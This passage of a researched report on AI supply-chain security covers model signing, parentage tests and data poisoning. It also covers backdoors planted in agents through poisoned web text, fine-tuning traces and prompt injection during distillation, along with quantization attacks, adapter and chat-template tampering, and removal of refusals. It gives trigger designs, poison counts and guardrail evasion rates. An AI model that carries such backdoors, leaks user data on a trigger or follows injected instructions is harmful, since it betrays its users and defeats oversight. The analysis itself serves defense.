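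If she signs the model immediately after training, users can confirm that they have the file she produced even if they don't trust the hub. The hub matters because a great many files pass through it. In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face's internal systems using a malicious dataset, and OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face saw no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Users could check this for themselves only if they had a signature, or a hash from elsewhere.

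Google also argued that signatures would expose impersonations, because a tampered model would either fail the check or lead back to the person who signed it. The second part seems optimistic, because a signature leads back to an account, and an attacker can create one for the purpose. The fake Llama and Mistral models came from a new account whose owner is still unknown. Signatures work better for recognizing a publisher the user already knows than for catching an unknown attacker.

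The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that had worked on the idea with Google, published a specification for model signing in 2025. A single signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file in the model, so it protects the configuration and any custom code along with the weights. It should cover all of these, because the harmful parts of both impersonations were outside the weights. The checking software also has to reject files that aren't on the list, or an attacker could add a malicious file without changing the signed ones.

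Nvidia has signed the models in its own catalog since 2025, but getting signing adopted across public hubs is harder. Publishers gain little from signing if users don't check signatures, and users can't insist on signatures if most models have none. In 2023, Google planned to build signing and checking into the software that saves and loads models, and to have hubs mark signed models with a badge. Building them into the software would help more, because a user fooled by a copied model card may not notice a missing badge.

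### Signing the training record

Google proposed documenting how a developer made a model by applying SLSA's build levels to training runs. The system that trains the model would produce a signed record of everything that went into it. If someone later found a vulnerability in training software, developers could search these records for the models they needed to retrain.

Google considered the existing rules sufficient in principle but said they needed more work on describing datasets and earlier models, the inputs that people most want to know about. The build services it recommended at the time also suited only training that doesn't need specialized chips, which ruled out large language models.

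*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes what such records might contain and how a company could act on them. A record's training claims identify the data, the code, the software environment, the main settings, the chips, and the times and logs of the run. Its release claims give the model's name and hash, its file format, whether it includes custom code, the results of scans and tests, and the permissions it needs to run. The publisher signs the claims and ties them to the model's hash, so nobody can attach a good record from one model to another.

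A company would then put a gate between the outside world and its systems. The gate checks signatures, refuses dangerous file formats and scans the files, then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it until somebody has looked at it. In their example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate holds it and records what is missing, so the team can convert the file or ask the publisher for evidence. If the company also has a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files, it can load the model there, and an unexpected network connection would be reason to block it.

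The design sensibly avoids relying on most models having good records, and limits the damage from a wrong decision by restricting the files and network connections that even an approved model can use. These restrictions would have helped against the fake Llama, whose program had to upload what it stole.

The gate's effectiveness is an open question because the paper describes a planned evaluation but reports no measurements. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious models collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors, which are behaviors that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. They define coverage as the share of steps in these attacks where at least one of the gate's rules takes effect.

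That measure could make the gate look better than it is. A rule that quarantined every unsigned model would catch nearly all attacks on unsigned models, but it would also stop most legitimate models, and employees would start asking for exceptions. The planned measurements of false alarms, exceptions and delays will therefore better show whether a company could tolerate the system. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static scans can't fully detect backdoors, which are the hardest case.

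### Testing parentage without records

If the records are missing or in doubt, an investigator can sometimes work out whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights. Two models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated ones, even if they learn from the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model stays recognizably close to its parent.

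The order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match leaves the model's answers exactly the same. An investigator can use this to turn a comparison of weights into a test with a known error rate. To test whether model B came from model A, she measures how similar their weights are, then shuffles A many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, A's original order has no special connection to B, so it should be no more likely to score highest than any shuffled order. If B came from A, the original order should match far better.

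With *T* shuffles, of which *k* score at least as high as the original, the probability of a result this strong arising by chance is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the original score, *p* is 0.001. The calculation assumes that training began from random numbers and treated all units in a layer alike, which is normally a reasonable assumption.

A low value shows that the models are related but doesn't show how. B may come from A, A may come from B, or both may come from a third model. Someone who wants to hide a copy can also shuffle its units before publishing it, and the investigator must then match the units before comparing the models. The test also requires both sets of weights, so an outsider could not have run it on Composer 2, which Cursor offered only as a service.

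In that situation she can give the downloaded model and its suspected parent the same prompts, count how often they choose the same next word, and then compare the downloaded model with models she knows to be unrelated in the same way. Suppose it agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 540. If the two counts are treated as independent samples, the difference of 8 percentage points is about 3.6 times its standard error of 2.2 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

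The two models may also be similar because they learned from similar data, or because one developer trained a model on the other's answers, which passes on habits without passing on any weights. The result also depends on which unrelated models are used for comparison. If they are all older or much smaller than the pair being tested, two good modern models will look related simply because both tend to be right.

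Even a fairly accurate test can wrongly flag many models when most of those tested are unrelated. Suppose a hub checks 10,000 models for descent from a base model with a known flaw, and 200 of them descend from it. A test that finds 90% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 180 models correctly and 98 incorrectly, so about a third of the flags would be false. That is tolerable if the hub responds to a flag by asking for more information, but much less so if it publicly alleges copying.

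In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed, from similarities in the weights, that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Huawei's AI laboratory denied having built Pangu by further training another company's model. A high similarity score can't settle such a dispute without knowing how often unrelated models score as high on the same measure. Training records could settle it more directly, but Huawei would be supplying them, so an outsider would want to know that Huawei had signed them before the accusation.

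## How much training data must an attacker control?

About 250 documents may be enough to teach a model a simple behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest experiment of its kind when it appeared, found this for models trained on anywhere from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. It is much less clear whether so few documents could make a commercial model do something dangerous. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data.

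### From a web page to a training run

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually build a model. They gather text from the web, code repositories and public datasets, remove duplicates and low-quality material, train a general model on what is left, and then fine-tune it.

Someone with a personal blog can write anything on a page of programming advice, readers may be able to add comments, and whoever buys the blog's domain name after it lapses can replace the whole page. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, then copies the page into an archive. Anyone who runs the crawl or can get into its storage could alter the copy.

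A developer may also buy data. The seller decides what to include and may have bought or crawled the material itself, so the buyer may not know where a given file came from. A breach at one seller can affect several customers.

Other training data comes from people hired to write sample answers, label images or choose the better of two replies. Most of this data is used for fine-tuning, and a dishonest contractor can plant malicious examples while doing the job. Souly and colleagues think attackers could infiltrate these contractors but note that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

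Software then removes duplicates and filters the rest, and whoever maintains that software can let material through or keep it out. A malicious dataset can also compromise the computer that processes it, as well as the model trained on it. Axios reported that the dataset behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face exploited flaws in the company's data-processing software.

Finally, the developer's staff decide how much of each source to use and in what order. An insider at this stage can do more than any outsider, because no later step filters the data again.

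### A list of links is not a fixed dataset

Until 2023, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an outsider could change the data in the first place.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which the images can be downloaded. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with a caption for each. Its publishers distribute a list because the images would take up several hundred terabytes, and because copyright and privacy make copies risky. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. The list stays the same, but the owner of an address can change what it returns, and the address may have a new owner by then.

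Carlini and colleagues checked ten such datasets for images on expired domains that anyone could buy. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year or less. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

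The attack only works on people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To count them, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. In six months they recorded more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. When the goal was to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

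Wikipedia has a related weakness. Developers train on periodic snapshots of it, and a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits to test this, and they concede that bans and limits on editing would probably lower the figure. Even a small part of that 6.5% would be a lot of text, though. Souly and colleagues estimate that the full 6.5% would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set.

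The researchers looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-domain attack. In one dataset of about 3 million images, they found a single domain that had changed both its owner and its pictures, and it belonged to a reseller showing an advertisement. In LAION-400M they found nothing malicious, but they could examine only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered images. Many of those alterations would have been harmless resizing, which makes a real attack harder to spot.

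Six datasets, including four from LAION, have since published hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Anyone who uses the published hashes with this option can exclude images that have changed since they were hashed. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

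### What 250 documents did

Carlini's estimates are mostly shares of a dataset, as was usual at the time. If an attacker needs a fixed share, larger models are safer, because they train on more data and even 0.1% of it soon becomes more than an attacker can practically write. Souly and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether an attacker does need a fixed share.

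The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power, so the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of data, to see whether extra clean data would dilute the poison in a model of the same size.

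The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to train the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The researchers gave each finished model 300 openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable each token is, so it is low for normal prose and high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size and every amount of clean data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherent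 text.

A second set of experiments tested a different behavior, switching from English to German after a trigger phrase. To save money, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often. Each poisoned sample had less effect when the samples were concentrated in a few training steps than when they were spread over many. The models did not switch language without the trigger, and mostly did not switch for similar but incorrect phrases.

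The number needed was sometimes much higher than 250. In one of the Pythia tests, the researchers used training steps made up entirely of poisoned text, and the attack's success rate became high after about four such steps, or roughly 4,000 samples at 1,024 per step. The dense packing probably explains some of the difference. For a given behavior and training method, the number needed stayed nearly constant as the amount of clean data changed. The same was broadly true when the team poisoned fine-tuning data instead.

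### How a fixed count becomes a smaller share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. If *N* is the number of documents, *L* their average length and *D* the size of the whole dataset in tokens, then

share = (*N* × *L*) / *D*

With *N* and *L* fixed, doubling the dataset halves the attacker's share of it. The table compares this with an attacker who did need 0.1% of the data.

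| Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600-million model) | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 260 billion (13-billion model) | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 15 trillion (the amount Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5) | 0.0000028% | About 8.9 million |

One person could write 250 web pages, but writing 8.9 million and getting a crawler to collect them all would be a large and conspicuous operation. If the attack depends on the number of pages rather than their share of the data, a growing dataset also helps the attacker, because it draws on more places where those 250 pages could appear.

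The last row is an extrapolation to a dataset about 58 times as large as any that Souly and colleagues tested. They suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. That would also explain why a percentage was a poor guide. Chen and colleagues report that poisoning 0.001% of tokens was enough to degrade a medical model's answers, but that figure doesn't show whether an attacker facing ten times as much data would need ten times as much poison.

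### Does this apply to the models people use?

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behavior to plant, since the model only has to stop making sense. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. It also notes that frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

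The best test of a more harmful behavior came in October 2026. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They poisoned up to 0.1% of the text to make a coding agent download and run an attacker's program when it encountered a trigger. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent, training it first on sample answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on command-line tasks. The attacker had no influence over these three stages and didn't know what they would contain.

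At 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of test requests for the largest model when the trigger was a kind of file path that the target company's own staff might type. It succeeded on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that someone had to insert into text the agent would read. Both figures count a request as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs only one success, but the success rate for a single attempt would be lower.

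A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the rate fell to 1.4%, based on a single training run. The poison still had some effect, since the agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly's 250. Roughly the same volume of text that reliably produced gibberish in Souly's experiment therefore produced a harmful command only occasionally here. The models, triggers and measurements differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results suggest that harder behaviors need more poisoned data.

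Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results can't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. Larger models were more vulnerable to the same poison. With the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments using gibberish and a switch to French, in which sensitivity to the poison depended on how far training had progressed as well as on model size. A figure such as 250 is therefore specific to a particular way of training and can't be treated as a single threshold for all models.

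The other big uncertainty is whether planted behavior survives later training. Hu and colleagues list Souly's study among those where it did, but Souly and colleagues report nearly the opposite in an appendix. They trained the poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, as a stand-in for safety training, and the planted language switching almost disappeared. They don't regard this as a realistic test, and it was probably too favorable to the defender, since the examples targeted the exact behavior the researchers had planted, which a real developer wouldn't know.

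This may explain some of the disagreement. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so it opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. Souly and colleagues note that most such backdoors did not survive in earlier work by Zhang and colleagues (2024). Zhang's gibberish backdoor did survive, and ordinary training examples contain little that bears on what should follow a meaningless phrase. Hu's clean training was not aimed at correcting a false belief about one company's file paths either, and the success rate with that trigger barely moved, from 92.0% after the first stage to 92.7% after the last.

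In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on clean examples cut the rate of a planted behavior from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Further training by trial and error did not reliably reduce it. But the researchers had put the behavior directly into a finished model, so the result is weaker evidence about poisoned web data.

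In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poisoning after clean fine-tuning, the reverse of Hu's trend. They simulated people posting in public discussions to make a model prefer one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The model sizes in the two studies overlap only slightly, and the planted behaviors also differed. A general preference can show up in any conversation on the subject, where fine-tuning might weaken it, while a triggered command stays hidden until its trigger appears. Neither team tested that explanation, so we can't assume that frontier models are either more or less resistant.

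### What the defenses catch

Content hashes catch a file that someone swapped after publication, but not one that was already bad. They also reject files with harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues found that 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have left the user with about a third of the dataset. A looser hash that ignores resizing would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it.

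For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed holding each snapshot back while trusted editors undo bad edits. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. The vandalism still missed would tend to be on quiet pages, in languages with few editors, or subtle enough to look like honest contributions.

A developer can also favor sources it trusts and use less anonymous text. This makes an attack harder, but developers usually judge a website as a whole, and an attacker may control only a comment on a trusted one. An expired domain can keep its good reputation after an attacker buys it. Strict limits would also remove much of the variety that makes web text useful, including most writing by people without an established publisher.

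The share of poisoned documents a filter must catch depends on how many the attacker gets into the crawl. If the attacker manages only 250, a filter that removes 60% leaves 100, which was too few in Souly's experiment, so Hu and colleagues' claim that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison is too strong in that case. But documents are easy to produce, and if the attacker gets 10,000 into the crawl, even a filter that catches 97.5% leaves 250. Filters can also remove good documents. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens would hold about 9 billion documents of the same length as the poisoned ones, so wrongly removing just 1% of the good ones would discard about 90 million.

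Filtering also works only if the poisoned documents have some detectable feature. Souly's documents ended in random tokens, which software could easily flag. Hu's most effective documents looked like routine technical writing and stated the false rule in ordinary prose. They worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could more easily spot. Bouaziz and colleagues got models to learn a response to a chosen prompt even though neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training data, so a search for the trigger would find nothing.

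Deduplication removes repeated text, mainly to save computing power and improve quality. It would stop an attacker who posted one page 250 times, but not one who wrote 250 different pages. Language models make that easy, and Hu and colleagues used one to vary the topic and style of every document. Software that looks for near-copies would do better, but such documents need to share only a short phrase or idea.

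That leaves testing the finished model. Ordinary tests are of little use because they don't include the trigger. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean one. Guessing the trigger is also difficult when similar phrases have no effect. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training made the Pythia models respond even less to similar phrases, while the backdoor faded only slowly. Testers have a better chance with a trigger that occurs naturally. If a company's file paths set off the behavior, realistic trials on the company's machines could reveal it, although the model's developer might never run such trials.

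Given these gaps, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent is about to do instead of relying on clean data. Software can block an unexpected download, or ask the user first, even if the trigger is unknown. Subtly insecure code from a compromised model would be much harder to catch this way, because the user asked for code.

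## What can change between a base model and the version people run?

The weights, the precision at which they are stored, and the text the model reads can all change, and the changes are often made by people the base developer doesn't know. Even if the developer kept poisoned material out of its training data, its safety tests cover only the model it released.

Ajax, an "uncensored" model for home computers from the YouTuber PewDiePie, has been through several of these changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs*, he fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used a tool called Heretic to remove its tendency to refuse requests. He also wanted to train it a little on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI banned him twice while he was working on it. For the next version he planned more training,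 another round of refusal removal, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save memory) and finally benchmarks. It is right to test last, because the tests then cover the file that people will run, and Alibaba's tests of Qwen3.5-9B reveal little about that file.

| Modification | What changes | Who usually makes it | What the base developer's tests no longer cover |
|---|---|---|---|
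| Fine-tuning | The weight file | Companies, researchers, hobbyists | Refusals, and anything else the new training affects |
| Adapter | Nothing in the base file; the user loads a second file with it | The same groups | The base model and adapter running together |
| Merging | A new weight file replaces two or more old ones | Mostly hobbyists and small laboratories | The mixture, which none of the original developers has seen |
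| Distillation | The weight file of the model that learns | Developers who want a smaller or cheaper model | Habits picked up from the other model |
| Quantization | The weight file, rewritten with less precise numbers | The base developer, volunteers, hosting companies | Answers that depend on small differences between numbers |
| Chat template | A small script, inside the model file or beside it | The base developer, then anyone who converts the model | The text that the model actually receives |

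### Fine-tuning

A company might fine-tune a base model on its own support conversations so that the model answers customers in the house style. The training changes weights throughout the model, including some that affect behavior the company hadn't considered. Afterwards, the company will probably test little besides whether the support answers have improved.

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, through fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning can easily undo this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) cites Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests. Ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened its refusals, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so the numbers may not hold for current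 models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend repeating the safety tests after a model has changed, which seems like the minimum a company should do.

People who modify a model sometimes remove its refusals on purpose. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Abliteration means finding the internal pattern that accompanies a refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. Anyone who modifies a downloadable model can therefore remove its safety training.

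Fine-tuning can also add behavior that the company never asked for. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this on agents. Developers often fine-tune an agent on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make an agent send a user's private information to an outside server whenever a certain harmless-looking piece of text appeared. They tried altering the traces directly, supplying a base model that already had the backdoor, and planting instructions where an agent collecting traces would find them.

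For the first route they used two standard tests: τ-Bench, where an agent uses tools to handle a shop's customer requests, and WebArena, where it works on websites. The models were small, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On τ-Bench, they added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones. With 40 the agent never leaked anything, and with 80 it leaked in 1% of tasks, but with 100 (2.5%) it leaked in 97%. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples among about 45,000 (1%) made the agent leak in 99% of tasks, and the smallest number that had any effect was 225.

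The jump between 80 and 100 traces suggests that even a mediocre filter could defeat an attacker who had supplied just enough. But an attacker who didn't know the exact threshold would supply more, since extra traces are easy to supply. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded in 47% of tasks on a model with 3 billion parameters and in more than 99% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

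When 5% of the WebArena examples were poisoned, a trigger in ordinary language worked 98% of the time, compared with 8% for a random string of similar length. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern with poisoned web text.

The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones, so a developer who watched only performance would not have noticed the attack. This depended on the attacker's goal. When the researchers trained an agent to visit an attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its work, a drop that somebody would surely have investigated.

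Boisvert and colleagues also ran the poisoned examples through four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe content. None caught more than 8% of them. The one with the best detection rate, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data, because those tasks contain addresses and card numbers.

For the second route, the researchers tested whether a company could remove a base model's bad behavior by fine-tuning it on clean data. They fine-tuned poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the agents still leaked in more than 90% of τ-Bench tasks and all WebArena tasks. However, half of the τ-Bench training data and a quarter of the WebArena data had been poisoned, far more than an attacker needed, which may have made the behavior harder to remove. Clean fine-tuning removed most of a planted behavior in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in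 LLM Agent Post-Training*.

In a fairer test, researchers started with a model trained on traces of which 5% were poisoned. They trained it further by trial and error on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each task it completed. Its completion rate rose from 35% to about 45%, but its leak rate stayed above 99%. An agent can complete a customer's task while leaking the customer's data, so rewarding completion does not discourage leaking.

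One defense compares the fine-tuned weights with the base weights, finds the main directions of change, and flags tasks that activate those directions unusually strongly. In tests, it flagged every poisoned case, but also 97% of the harmless τ-Bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena ones, so a warning was almost no evidence of poisoning.

### Adapters and merging

An adapter changes a model's behavior without touching the base weight file. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, and the usual kind of adapter, a low-rank adapter or LoRA, holds a compact correction to some of them:

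*W′* = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is the original matrix, *W′* is the matrix the adapted model uses, and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices in the adapter. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so together they hold 131,072, or 0.78% as many as *W*.

Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so these few numbers can alter every number in *W*, though not independently. For example, at rank 1, a column (1, 2, 3) times a row (4, 5, 6) gives the rows (4, 5, 6), (8, 10, 12) and (12, 15, 18). Adding these to a 3 by 3 matrix changes all nine of its numbers, but each row of changes is a multiple of the first. A small adapter can therefore have a large effect, including removing refusals or adding a backdoor.

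Adapters also create a gap in verification. A user who checks the hash of the base file will find that it matches the developer's, but the model she runs uses *W′*. If she loads two adapters at once, perhaps nobody has tested that combination, since even ten adapters for the same model make 45 possible pairs.

An adapter repository can also carry ordinary malware. *Malicious ML Model Report* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository that was presented as test LoRA weights and detected by monitoring what it did when loaded. This is one researcher's own report, and it concerns the files around the adapter rather than anything specific to low-rank corrections.

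The simplest way to merge an adapter is to compute *W* + *BA* once and save the result as a new weight file. Chatr Labs did this with a rank-128 adapter for Qwen-Image-2.1, an image model. For the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix above, an adapter of that rank would have 6.25% as many values as the matrix itself. In *Chatr Labs Releases Its Most Capable Unrestricted Qwen-Image-2.1 Model*, Lin lists nine builds of the merged model at different precisions. A merged file contains no separate adapter to inspect. Someone with the original weights could subtract them to recover the change, though rounding would make the result less exact for the low-precision builds.

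People also merge whole models, often by averaging their weights. Suppose two hobbyists fine-tune the same base model, one for fiction and one for code, and a third averages the results. The new weights are

*W* + ½*Δ*₁ + ½*Δ*₂

where *Δ*₁ and *Δ*₂ are the changes that each hobbyist made. If the fiction model had a backdoor, half of the change behind it is still there. That might be enough to preserve the behavior or it might not, and the same goes for any safety training that only one of the two models received. Tests of the two original models can't settle either question.

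Repository names often include such a history, but uploaders don't have to prove that any of it is true, and attackers imitate these names. The Hacker News lists a malicious repository whose name described a Qwen model distilled from the reasoning of Claude 4.6 Opus and converted to another format. The repository belonged to the second account that HiddenLayer linked to the fake Privacy Filter.

### Distillation

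Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Comparing their weights won't reveal the connection. The company that owns the teacher may never have agreed to the distillation, as OpenAI's ban on PewDiePie suggests.

The third route in *Malice in Agentland* exploits distillation. Collecting traces from people is expensive, so developers have a strong teacher agent work on websites and with tools, then train a cheaper student on its traces. An attacker who controls one of the websites can hide an instruction in it. If the teacher follows the instruction, its mistake becomes a training example, and the attacker has poisoned the dataset without access to it.

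Boisvert and colleagues planted such instructions in a tool for τ-Bench and in web pages for WebArena. The τ-Bench dataset contained 200 poisoned traces among about 4,000 (5%). The WebArena dataset contained 1,242 among about 54,000 (2.3%), even after other models had labelled the traces and removed the poor ones. When the same instruction later appeared, the student models leaked data in 100% of τ-Bench tasks and 92% of WebArena tasks.

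Prompt injection works on many untrained agents too, and before fine-tuning the same instruction worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After fine-tuning, it worked nearly every time. Part of the increase might come from the student becoming better at using tools and following what it reads. The best way to rule that out would be a comparison with a student trained on clean traces.

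Meanwhile, the τ-Bench student's success rate on its ordinary tasks rose from 23% to 44%, so a developer would have good reason to be pleased with it.

In at least one test, screening worked better here than it had against direct poisoning. A guardrail model called AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned web traces without flagging any clean ones. That is a respectable result, and the paper's summary that the guardrails fail is a little harsh. But AprielGuard would still have missed almost 400 poisoned traces, more than the 225 that had some effect in the earlier experiment. On τ-Bench, the best detector found 21% of the poisoned traces while flagging half of the clean data. Two guardrails that monitored the finished agents did little. The better one lowered the leak rate on WebArena from 92% to 85%, and neither lowered it on τ-Bench.

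These agents were weak by current standards, since even the trained WebArena student completed only about 16% of its tasks. They also had a tool that could send data to an outside address. Blocking such connections would stop this leak, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose another action, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

In all of these experiments, the bad behavior was visible in the training data on close inspection. Distillation can also pass on traits that aren't visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered the lists and trained a student model on them, and the student came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base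 models, so a Qwen model trained on OpenAI's outputs should be much less exposed. The risk is higher when a developer uses one fine-tuned version of a model to write training data for another version of the same model.

### Quantization

A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes if each weight uses 16 bits, and about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on many home graphics cards. Volunteers often make these smaller copies within days of a release. Hosting companies make them too, sometimes without telling their customers.

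The usual format for home use is GGUF, which keeps the weights, settings and chat template in a single file. Pillar Security (2025), an AI security company, counted more than 1.5 million GGUF files on public platforms. It estimates that quantization makes models 50% to 75% smaller while they still perform "surprisingly" well.

A modified model can perform well on average and still give different answers from the original. Suppose a model subtracts two weights from a third and refuses a request if the result is above zero.

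| Precision | Calculation | Result | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.64 − 0.26 − 0.36 | +0.02 | Refuses |
| Rounded to the nearest 0.05 | 0.65 − 0.25 − 0.35 | +0.05 | Refuses |
| Rounded to the nearest 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 | −0.1 | Complies |

The third version does not refuse, though a tester who checked the first two could reasonably expect it to. Real models combine billions of weights, and their quantization methods are more sophisticated than the one in this example, so most rounding errors cancel out and most answers stay the same. The answers at risk of changing are those where the model was nearly undecided, including borderline refusals.

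An attacker can choose weights whose rounding errors don't cancel. Every weight between 0.55 and 0.65 becomes 0.6 in the coarse version, so many different models become the same model after rounding. *Mind the Gap* describes an attack that uses this to build a model that looks harmless at full precision but misbehaves once someone converts it to GGUF. Similar attacks already existed for simpler kinds of rounding. The GGUF attack worked on three popular language models and nine of GGUF's number formats.

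The attacker publishes full-precision weights that pass every test, and a volunteer who converts them to run on small computers can unknowingly produce the harmful version. The only reliable protection is to test each file that people will use, which would mean nine rounds of testing for the Chatr Labs model.

### The chat template

Before every reply, the chat template turns the conversation into the continuous text that the model reads. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* shows that the format differs between models. Google's Gemma 4 uses one marker before the word "user" and another after the user's message, while another model, LFM2, uses different markers. If the template uses the wrong markers, the model receives text unlike anything in its training on conversations.

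The template is a small program, so it can also add words. Someone could edit it to insert "recommend Acme printers" into every conversation, so that when a user asks which printer to buy, the model recommends Acme. The weights would still be exactly the ones the base developer tested, and the inserted words would never appear in the user's chat window, so she would have no reason to suspect tampering.

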